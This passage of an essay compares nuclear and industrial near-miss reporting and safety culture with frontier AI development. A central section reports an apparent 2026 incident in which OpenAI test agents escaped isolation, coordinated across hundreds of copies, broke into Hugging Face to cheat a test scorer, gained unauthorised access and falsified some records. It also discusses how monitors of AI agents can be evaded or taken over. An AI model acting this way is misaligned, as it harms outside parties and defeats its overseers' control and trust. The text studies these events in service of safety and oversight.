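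By then a Soviet court had sentenced the plant's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer to ten years in prison. Yet Soviet engineers had begun modifying the rods and fuel of the other RBMKs soon after the accident, so people with access to the facts evidently knew the design was dangerous. The international explanation did not reflect that knowledge until six years after the accident.

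### How American reactors report near misses

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires plant owners to report the most urgent events by telephone within hours, and to send a written licensee event report on a wider range of events within 60 days. For example, a plant must report a fault that could have stopped a safety system from working, or a common-cause failure, even if nobody was hurt. The written report must be detailed enough for an engineer from another plant to follow, and it must give the cause, the safety significance, any similar earlier events and the planned corrections. The commission publishes these reports.

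In 1978, nobody had the job of turning warnings in incident reports into instructions for plants. After the Three Mile Island accident the next year, both the regulator and the industry assigned people to read the reports and act on them. The regulator sends notices to other plants, and some of its bulletins require a written reply. INPO, the industry's organization, picks out significant events, writes recommendations and checks during its visits whether plants have followed them.

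The regulator has run the Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979 to judge which events came closest to disaster. Its analysts estimate how likely core damage was, given what had gone wrong. For a sudden event such as a power cut, they assign a probability of 1 to everything that happened, leave the remaining safeguards at their usual failure rates, and calculate the chance that enough of those safeguards would also have failed. This chance is called the conditional core damage probability.

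For a fault that lay undiscovered, they calculate the extra risk while it lasted:

added probability ≈ (yearly risk with the fault − yearly risk without it) × years

A fault that raises the yearly risk from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 20 × 10⁻⁵ for three months adds a risk of 18 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.25, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. An event generally counts as a precursor if its risk reaches one in a million (10⁻⁶), and as a significant precursor if it reaches one in a thousand (10⁻³).

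On 10 August 2020 a violent windstorm cut all outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa for about 25 hours. The reactor shut down and both diesel generators started. Debris in the river water then clogged a strainer in one of the two systems that cooled the diesels, and operators had to bypass the strainer. The programme's analysts put the probability of core damage, given these events, at about 8 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 1,250.

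A calculation with invented round numbers shows how a figure of that size arises. The power cut happened, so its probability is 1. Suppose each diesel had a 1 in 30 chance of failing during the 25 hours. If the failures were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 900, but debris could have blocked both cooling systems, so an analyst might raise it to 1 in 100. The staff could still have cooled the core with steam-driven pumps and portable equipment. If the chance of that failing was 8 in 100, the result is 1 × 0.01 × 0.08 = 8 × 10⁻⁴. Nobody was hurt and no fuel melted, so a record of injuries and releases would have missed this event, even though it fell just short of the "significant" threshold.

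An event at Davis-Besse in 2002 did cross it, at about 6 × 10⁻³ by the analysts' estimate. Boric acid leaking from the cooling system had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless lining to hold the pressure. Staff found the hole during inspections that the regulator had requested after cracks turned up at another plant, so circulating reports helped. But the acid had been leaking for years, and people at the plant had seen the deposits and rust without understanding what they meant.

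American reactors have had no core melt since 1979. This is encouraging but weak evidence that near-miss reporting works, because plants also changed their training, equipment and management in those years. The scores also cover only the accident sequences that analysts thought to include in the model. An analyst who trusted TEPCO's official tsunami estimate of 6.1 metres would have seen little danger in keeping generators on low ground at Fukushima.

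### The Hugging Face breach

AI developers faced a comparable test in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent carried out more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could attack software, and had switched off the filters that block such work in its public products. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access.

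*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest outside account of the attack on Hugging Face. The test runs began on 7 July. Roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which began on 11 July. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the agents could cheat it.

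Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the order of events from a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI learned that it was behind the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and a model had gained administrator access to a shared internal system on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. At a reactor, an event like the one in June would probably have led to a written report, even if it had no consequences, because a barrier had failed.

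Later disclosures included access to an Australian government website, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists among the summer's admissions. The case involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the public learned of it late. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other firms often disclosed such incidents weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only once independent researchers had discovered them. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and voluntarily promised to lean towards openness even when it was unsure how much an event mattered.

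### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked two nonprofits to examine the breach: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

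The original plan was a single two-day visit. At that stage the investigators had only about 285 of the records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied nearly 1,200 records chosen by a broader search. Each return visit led them to revise their findings substantially. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but this also means that the quality of the inquiry depended on the company's willingness to extend it.

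Three people could not have read the material. Many of the records were several million tokens long. Tokens are the fragments of text that models process, and each is about three quarters of an English word. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 records would total nearly a billion words, and one person reading eight hours a day would need more than 20 years to finish them. The investigators therefore had agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the attackers had also run on.

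Wijk and colleagues report that the analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records they were reading. The investigators noticed no deliberate lying but could not rule it out. Greenblatt later complained, in remarks quoted by Mother Jones, that the output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Using agents to analyse other agents' records is a little like Kemeny's staff asking the control-room crew's colleagues to summarise the evidence. The broad facts, such as the number of messages and the dates, are much more reliable than the accounts of what particular agents were trying to do.

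The agreed terms limited the inquiry more than the shortage of time did. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, nearly all about the models and their behaviour. The investigators did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intruders had got, or how well the company had responded. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, apart from the general terms of the engagement. The investigators stated that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they marked it. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

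Kemeny's commission had six months, could compel testimony and was ordered to examine the institutions. Its most useful finding was that people had known about the danger and had not acted. Here, the agreement left out the equivalent questions of what OpenAI knew between May and July and who decided to carry on. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organisational failures.

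In that respect the inquiry resembled INSAG-1, in which able people also depended on what the responsible organisation chose to give them. It was better than INSAG-1 because the investigators worked from raw records and could test the company's account against them. They published on 26 August, six weeks after the attack, whereas Kemeny took seven months. METR wants deeper inquiries that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that such inquiries could take weeks or months.

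California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it had lost control of its agents in at least 80 incidents. According to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the problem and that every major AI developer shared it. No court has yet tested the allegations. A lawsuit may bring documents to light, but its purpose is to establish liability, which gives the defendant good reason to say as little as possible.

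### What AI developers must report

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law, says the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. The law produced no such evidence about the Hugging Face breach. A state official told legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

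Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why some incidents need not be reported. The laws of California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

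When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, METR and Redwood estimated that about 7% of the records they had examined contained small falsifications by the agents. That makes the case for deception considerably stronger, but the developer would still have to accept that the event showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Under such a rule, a company has to judge that risk, which is the hardest question about an incident, before it knows whether to report it. Under the nuclear rules, operators only have to determine whether certain equipment failed or certain systems started, and analysts then use the report to assess the risk.

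| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US reactors | Listed faults and events, with or without harm | Hours by telephone; 60 days in writing |
| California, SB 53 | Injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same definition as California | 72 hours |
| EU, AI Act and its code of practice | Serious harm; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type |

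The European rules apply most closely to the breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the accompanying voluntary code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act regulates models on the European market, and the model that carried out most of the attack was an unreleased research system, so it is debatable whether the Act covers the breach.

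Under California's law, other companies would learn little even from a reportable event. The report form, as set out by Counsel Stack, covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not cover causes, earlier similar events or corrections. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, so engineers at other companies could not use the reports the way reactor engineers use licensee event reports.

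Wider reporting has drawbacks. Developers could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports, and a company that admits more than its rivals invites more scrutiny. According to Bonta's office, his figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's own admissions. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, confidentiality for trade secrets, and the option of pooling reports anonymously. Applying the same reporting duty to every developer would also reduce the disadvantage of being candid, because withholding a report would be an offence.

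In November a panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that California widen its reporting duty and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The recommendations would take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

### What a precursor score for AI would need

With more reports, analysts would have to rank them. Reactor analysts can do this because they have an agreed outcome to avoid, a list of the ways to reach it, and failure rates drawn from decades of operation. For AI, the outcome might be an agent running on computers that its developer cannot shut down. Analysts would have to set out the steps that lead there and estimate how often each barrier fails. Developers could measure some of these rates, for instance by staging escapes and counting how many their monitoring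 catches. They would also have to report their total number of agent runs, because ten escapes in a thousand runs call for a different response than ten in a million.

Multiplying such rates would be risky because this is a severe case of common-cause failure. The 1,200 agents were copies of a very small number of models and shared what they learned, so one agent's success made the next one's more likely.

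Reactor analysts give no credit for a pump that was out of service during an accident, however well it works at other times. The same rule would settle how to treat AI safeguards that somebody had switched off. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident, but those guardrails were switched off, so they would not count. The agents' isolation failed, and OpenAI's monitoring did not stop the attack. Hugging Face, an outside company, ended the agents' access to its systems.

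A count of surviving barriers would therefore rank the breach as very serious, but it would not give the probability of a catastrophe. One of the investigators called the breach a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). Arnold and Llerena thought it fell far short of the mass casualties that the state laws are meant to address. The published facts fit both views, because nobody has worked out the probability that agents that escape to cheat on a test will go on to do something worse.

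## Whether good organisation can prevent such accidents

Each of the five accidents followed a warning that somebody could have acted on, which suggests that better-run organisations might have avoided them. Social scientists have argued about this since the 1980s. One school holds that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. The other looked for organisations that run hazardous technology with almost no accidents and tried to learn how they do it.

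### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow drew his theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984) from Three Mile Island. One of the two properties he used to classify systems was interactive complexity, the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot readily see or understand. It is high where parts share connections, controls interact and staff rely on indirect readings. The crew at Three Mile Island, for example, judged how much water was in the reactor by the level in the pressuriser. Perrow called the opposite kind of system linear, such as an assembly line, where the failure of one station stops the stations after it and everyone can see why.

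Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others. Steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay, with little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow contrasts a dam with a university. When a dam fails, the cause is usually easy to understand, but nobody can hold back the water. A university has many unexpected interactions, but a colleague can take an absent teacher's class, and a dean can reverse a bad decision.

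| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research and development firms |

Perrow expected normal accidents, which he also called system accidents, in the top right corner. In these accidents, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, interact in a way that nobody foresaw, and the damage spreads before the operators can work out what is happening. Such accidents may be very rare. Perrow called them normal because they come from the structure of the system and would happen even if nobody did anything seriously wrong. He distinguished them from component failure accidents, which are much more common and are preventable.

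Perrow also thought that these systems need both central and local control, which conflict. Because the systems are tightly coupled, the response to a failure must be fast and directed from the top, where people can see the whole system. But the systems are also complex, and only the people next to the equipment can make sense of odd combinations of small failures. Perrow saw no clear way to have both kinds of control. He concluded that society should abandon, sharply cut back or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

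Engineers usually respond to a risk by adding a safeguard, but the safeguard is one more part that can fail or interact with the others. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

A safeguard that can cause accidents of its own may add more risk than it removes. Suppose an unprotected plant would have a major accident once in 100 years, and a safeguard stops 99 out of 100 of them. The yearly risk falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. If the safeguard also causes an accident once in 5,000 years, which nothing else can stop, the total is 0.0001 + 0.0002 = 0.0003, still far below 0.01. A second safeguard of the same kind would cut the original risk to 0.000001 but add another 0.0002 of its own, so the total would rise to about 0.0004.

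Three Mile Island fits Perrow's theory less well than he claimed. In his account, four failures, each easy to handle alone, together produced something nobody had foreseen. The accident did baffle the people in the control room, but some others in the industry had understood the crucial combination since the Davis-Besse incident.

Perrow's own classification also limits what the theory explains. He did not count Chernobyl as a system accident, nor the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. He wrote that in both cases designers, managers and workers had made large, clearly avoidable mistakes. If that is right, better organisation could have prevented two of the worst industrial disasters of the century, even though Perrow placed nuclear and chemical plants among the systems most prone to system accidents.

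### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. They chose air traffic control, the electricity grid run by the Californian company Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations, meaning ones that run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious failures.

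*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes landings the researchers observed on aircraft carriers. Jets land on a short, moving deck, where cables attached to four braking engines stop them. Separate teams set each engine by hand for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen as the settings are read out and react to any departure from the routine. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had handled 250,000 such landings, which took about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft from a wrong setting. The researchers estimated the rate of serious uncorrected errors at about one in a million, based on what experienced crew told them about the whole fleet.

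The Navy appears to have partly solved Perrow's dilemma about control. It has a steep hierarchy, but even the most junior sailor on deck must halt flight operations without asking anyone if he sees danger, and nobody punishes him if he is wrong. The crews were young, and almost all left within about 40 months, so the ship was constantly training people. The researchers thought this turnover helped, because newcomers questioned old habits and kept everyone from becoming complacent. Reliability also depended on time to practise. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to the crew and equipment were visibly higher.

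*Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) describes PG&E's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, where a research team spent more than 100 person-days over six months from autumn 1989. Radiation protection staff could stop work during refuelling, even though each of the two reactors earned about $2.4 million a day when running. The plant also set itself stricter standards than the regulator required. One manager would hand visiting inspectors a list of the plant's four or five worst problems and ask them to check his solutions. La Porte and Thomas did not claim that the plant was typical.

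In *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld turned from the structure of high-reliability organisations to the way their staff think. Weick and Sutcliffe later summarised this thinking as five habits: staff look for small signs of failure, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to the work itself, prepare to recover from surprises, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank.

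### How standards slip

Organisations can lose such habits gradually, without anyone deciding to give them up. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found an example in the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers found reasons to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, and that judgement became the starting point for the next one. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance. The crew at Three Mile Island had done the same on a small scale when they grew used to a high temperature in the pipe below a leaking valve.

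Some engineers objected to launching Challenger in cold weather because cold stiffened the seals. Kroll and colleagues conclude that permission to disagree is not enough, because pressure at NASA and its contractor kept these warnings from stopping the launch. People who object need access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over the outcome.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained why changes in working practices tend to reduce safety. Managers look for cheaper ways of working and staff look for easier ones. Both can see at once when they have succeeded, but not how close they have come to an accident, so under constant pressure to cut costs they gradually use up the safety margin.

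Decisions that several groups make independently can combine to cause an accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reproduces Rasmussen's analysis of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the crew had each made decisions without knowing how these affected the others. But a departure from the rules is not always a sign of danger. The paper also cites studies in which nuclear plant operators regularly modified their written instructions for sensible reasons.

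The published facts do not show whether the message boards that OpenAI's agents used for two months before the Hugging Face breach were an example of normalised deviance, although they look like one. Vaughan's term applies to people who see a warning and come to accept it, and no inquiry has established how much OpenAI's staff had seen, or whether anyone judged what they saw harmless.

### Sagan's test

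The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested the two theories on the US nuclear arsenal. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the military had the money, discipline and devotion to safety that high-reliability theory recommends, and there had never been an accidental nuclear war. Sagan searched formerly classified archives for close calls and asked which theory better explained them. He found that bombers had strayed into the Soviet warning network, that Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders, and that false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis had led radar operators to believe the United States was under attack.

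In one of his cases, a safeguard could have caused a false alarm. In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near the American early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. The bomber had been flying there so that its crew could confirm whether the base still existed if communications failed. If a bomb had gone off in the crash, it could have destroyed the base and cut off contact with the bomber at the same moment, which would have looked to commanders in the United States like the start of a Soviet attack.

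Sagan judged that Perrow's theory explained the record better, and he extended it by arguing that organisations contain groups with their own interests. People therefore hide mistakes or draw the lesson that suits them, and organisations learn much less from near misses than high-reliability theory assumes. This matches what happened to the warnings before Three Mile Island.

*A Limit to Safety* (2023), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that the military's close calls do not prove its systems reliable just because they all ended safely. It gives the example of a turkey that the farmer feeds every day until Thanksgiving. A long run without disaster is weak evidence of safety when even one disaster would be too many. Still, near misses alone cannot show that disaster was inevitable, since somebody or something prevented it each time.

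Neither theory is easy to refute. If a dangerous system has no accident, Perrow's supporters can say that it has not run for long enough, and if it has one through bad management, they can call it a component failure. Researchers also disagree about which accidents count as normal accidents. Rochlin and colleagues included Chernobyl and Bhopal, but Perrow denied that they qualified. Supporters of high-reliability theory, in turn, can stop calling an organisation highly reliable once it has a serious accident. For example, a newsletter from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2003), described the American submarine Greeneville as having gone from high to low reliability within hours. The submarine had struck and sunk a Japanese ship in 2001 after crew members failed to question their captain.

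*High reliability organizations* (2019) suggests making at least one of the theories testable by rating organisations on Weick and Sutcliffe's five habits before any of them has a serious failure. If the highly rated organisations then had no fewer accidents than the others, the habits would not be worth much.

The choice of examples is a problem too. Roberts acknowledged in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units her group had studied did not necessarily represent the larger organisations they belonged to. PG&E, one of those organisations, pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after one of its old power lines started a wildfire in 2018.

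The most damaging objection to high-reliability theory comes from Dulac and colleagues, who argue that aircraft carriers and air traffic control do not belong in Perrow's category of systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Controllers keep aircraft miles apart and divide the sky into sectors with limited contact between them, which leaves time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay its flights or send them elsewhere. These operations may be safe because people loosened the coupling, as Perrow recommended. Diablo Canyon is a better counterexample because a nuclear reactor is clearly tightly coupled, but it is a single plant that researchers observed for six months while it was running well.

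They are equally critical of Perrow. They think he was too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy (duplicate equipment and extra checks). Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling, and they can limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing every cause, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing why the ship might sink. Perrow did recommend redesign, so the disagreement is mostly about how often redesign is practical.

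### Frontier developers on Perrow's chart

Perrow classed research and development firms with universities, as organisations with complex interactions and loose coupling. A frontier developer's training runs mostly fit this description. They are complex because nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading its weights, and because engineers rely on indirect information such as test scores. Training by reward also creates a feedback loop, since the model produces the behaviour that the next round of training will strengthen or weaken.

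A training run is loosely coupled because engineers save copies of the weights as they go. If something looks wrong, they can stop, return to an earlier copy and change the next steps. This may cost a lot of money, but a halted run doesn't produce decay heat, as a reactor does after shutdown. The coupling becomes tighter once a model in training can use tools that reach the outside world, because restoring old weights would not undo a break-in to another company's computers.

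Fleets of agents are more like the nuclear plants. As the Hugging Face breach showed, agents can share both a model's faults and one another's discoveries, so a failure in one can quickly affect the rest. Agents also act faster than people can review their work.

A developer can loosen this coupling if it accepts slower work. It can run fewer agents at once, give each its own passwords, block messages between them and make them wait for approval before risky steps. Similar separation made air traffic control safer. Perrow believed that American reactors were tightly coupled partly because companies had scaled up a naval design to save money, while Canada's reactors were reportedly more forgiving but less efficient. AI developers face a similar choice, and they can change their minds far more cheaply than the owner of a finished reactor. However, a developer can switch the agents off only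 while they run on computers it controls.

Perrow's warning about safeguards also applies to AI. A developer may use a second model to monitor its agents and stop suspicious ones. The monitor needs access to their records and the power to interrupt their work, so an intruder who takes it over gains both. If the monitor is a copy of the model it checks, it may also miss the same problems.

### Which habits AI developers could copy

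La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in high-reliability organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing. Frontier AI developers do not understand their systems that well. Dulac and colleagues compare aircraft carriers with the space shuttle, which flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems among about 4,000 critical components. AI developers also work with unresolved problems, which makes them much more like NASA than like the carriers.

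Some of the carriers' practices therefore transfer only partly. The people who listen to the brake settings can catch an error because each aircraft has a correct setting. A developer could use the same kind of check to confirm that a test environment has no internet access or that an agent has only the passwords it needs, but not to confirm that a new model is safe, because nobody knows what the correct result would be.

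Developers also have little chance to learn by repetition from their largest training runs, because they carry out few of them and each one differs from the last. They can learn from ordinary agent runs, which they observe in enormous numbers, much as the Navy learned from landings. Rochlin and colleagues pointed out that carriers had absorbed jets, angled decks and new landing systems, so reliable organisations can cope with change. But those changes took decades, whereas frontier developers release new models several times a year. The researchers also expected a navy new to large carriers to need several rounds of preparation, each lasting perhaps two or three years, and to lose lives while it learned.

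Drills work for failures that staff can stage safely. A company can practise cutting off a fleet of agents, cancelling passwords and warning an outside victim, and measure how long each takes. It cannot rehearse its response to an ability that no model has yet shown. Imagining such a failure is still useful, and Kroll and colleagues recommend the premortem, in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons. This makes it easier for people to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves.

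Other habits need neither stable technology nor long experience. Any developer can reward people for reporting mistakes, investigate small anomalies and let junior staff halt a test. The authority to halt may even suit AI better than it suits some older industries. Junior sailors on an aircraft carrier can safely have it because it only lets them call off a landing, which is nearly always the cautious choice. Stopping a training run is usually cautious too, but it is expensive, so staff may still hesitate to use their authority, as the managers of the platforms next to Piper Alpha did.

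Copying a practice that does not fit can do harm. If staff must complete a long checklist that catches nothing, they learn to skip it, and may then skip useful checks too. Kroll and colleagues warn that documents, audits and appointed critics can all become rituals. In the experiments they cite, a person told to play devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was not genuine.

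Their best evidence that software companies can adopt such habits is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Its main tool is the error budget, an amount of failure that managers agree to in advance. A service with a target of working 99.9% of the time may be down for the other 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once failures have used up the budget, engineers can delay new features until the service is stable again. Senior managers can usually overrule them, but must then accept a formal review.

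An AI developer could set similar limits on escapes from test environments or on the time its staff take to notice one. But an error budget assumes that some failures are acceptable, so it is useful only for frequent, minor events and not for catastrophes. It also works because a company quickly loses customers after an outage, which gives managers a commercial reason to keep their promise. Kroll and colleagues concede that where safety goes against a company's interests, outside forces such as regulation have to impose the limit.

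## Safety culture: what it is and whether it can be measured

An error budget limits failures only if managers keep to it when doing so costs them money. Inspections, permits and incident reports also depend on what people do when safety and output conflict. Safety culture is the nuclear industry's term for the shared values and habits that settle such conflicts. Inquiries into major accidents since Chernobyl have regularly found a poor safety culture. Recognising one before an accident would be much more useful, but has proved difficult.

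### From Chernobyl to a list of traits

The IAEA's expert group first applied the term "safety culture" to nuclear power in its 1986 report on Chernobyl, to explain why people there had known too little about the risks and had failed to act properly. In 1991 the group defined it in a short guide, INSAG-4, as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues get the attention they deserve as an overriding priority. A year later the group found the culture deficient among Soviet designers and regulators as well as at the Chernobyl plant.

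The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took up the idea after operators slept on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which it ordered to shut down in March 1987. Its 1989 policy statement, which the National Research Council describes as a response to inattentive and unprofessional conduct in control rooms, said managers had a duty to foster a safety culture at every plant. A second statement, in 2011, defined safety culture as the values and behaviour that result when leaders and staff jointly commit to emphasising safety over competing goals. The mention of competing goals makes this definition easier to apply, because an observer can look at what managers do when, for example, a repair would delay a restart. Neither statement is a regulation, and plants do not have to adopt the 2011 statement or change practices that conflict with it.

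The 2011 statement lists nine traits. INPO had published eight principles in 2004, and its later list of ten traits is essentially the regulator's nine plus decision-making. The examples below illustrate what a manager might have to do on an ordinary day to show each trait.

| Trait | What a manager might do |
|---|---|
| Leadership values and actions | Postpone a restart because a backup pump is doubtful, and tell staff why |
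| Problem identification and resolution | Give each reported fault an owner and a deadline, then check that the repair worked |
| Personal accountability | Record his own mistake in the log before the next shift finds it |
| Work processes | Hold up a job until the permit matches the equipment |
| Continuous learning | Read about a failure at another plant and find out whether the same part is installed here |
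| Environment for raising concerns | Thank a technician who stopped a job, even if the alarm was false |
| Effective safety communication | Tell the incoming shift exactly which equipment is out of service |
| Respectful work environment | Listen to a contractor's objection as carefully as a senior engineer's |
| Questioning attitude | Ask why a gauge has read high for a month |
| Decision-making (INPO only) | Ask for evidence that it is safe to continue, without waiting for proof that it is dangerous |

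Most of these actions take time, money or an awkward conversation, and the manager usually sees no benefit, because the doubtful pump would probably have worked. A company can also print the left-hand column on a poster and do nothing in the right-hand column. Before Fukushima, Japan had signed an international convention that required its nuclear operators to give safety due priority, and TEPCO had accepted the principle on paper. TEPCO admitted falsifying reports to its regulator in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998. IAEA guidance from 2002 warns against confusing a culture with its slogans and rituals, since the levels that matter lie deeper. Outsiders also have the most trouble observing those deeper levels.

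### Good figures at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a tall distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped in flammable liquid for about three hours without letting any out. A faulty gauge showed the level falling while the tower filled almost to the top. The liquid overflowed into an old drum whose chimney had no flare to burn off what came out. It shot from the chimney and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors in or near temporary offices that managers had allowed close to the equipment.

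The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal body that investigated the explosion, found that the refinery's injury rate in 2004 was far below the industry average, although three workers had died in accidents there that year. The rate counts a death the same as any other recordable injury, so a few deaths change it little.

BP's review panel, chaired by the former secretary of state James Baker, looked for the causes in how the company was run. BP's leaders had set clear expectations for personal safety but not for process safety. Refineries let inspections and repairs fall overdue, and some staff worked excessive overtime. Auditors focused much more on whether a refinery complied with the law than on whether its precautions worked. At some sites workers did not trust managers enough to speak openly. The panel did not find enough evidence to say whether BP had deliberately withheld safety money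 to save costs. People who believed they were taking safety seriously could have produced the same record. The panel recommended that BP track early signs of trouble, such as overdue inspections, and appoint an independent monitor to report to its board for five years.

In late 2004, before the explosion at Texas City, the refinery's manager hired consultants, the Telos Group, to measure the site's culture by surveying more than a thousand workers. In January 2005 the consultants reported that they had never seen a site where so many people felt they might die at work that day. The survey found a problem that didn't show up in the injury rate, but managers had only two months to act on it, and the refinery restarted the tower with the same drum and the same offices nearby.

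BP may have misread its injury figures again five years later. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, executives from BP and Transocean were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In 2002, staff at Davis-Besse found a hole in the reactor lid about 13 centimetres long and 15 deep, with a steel lining about one centimetre thick beneath it. The leak had left plenty of signs. For example, rust clogged the filters in the building's air monitors so quickly that staff were changing them every couple of days instead of about once a month. Since 1990, engineers had proposed cutting larger openings around the lid to allow proper inspection and cleaning, but managers had repeatedly put the work off.

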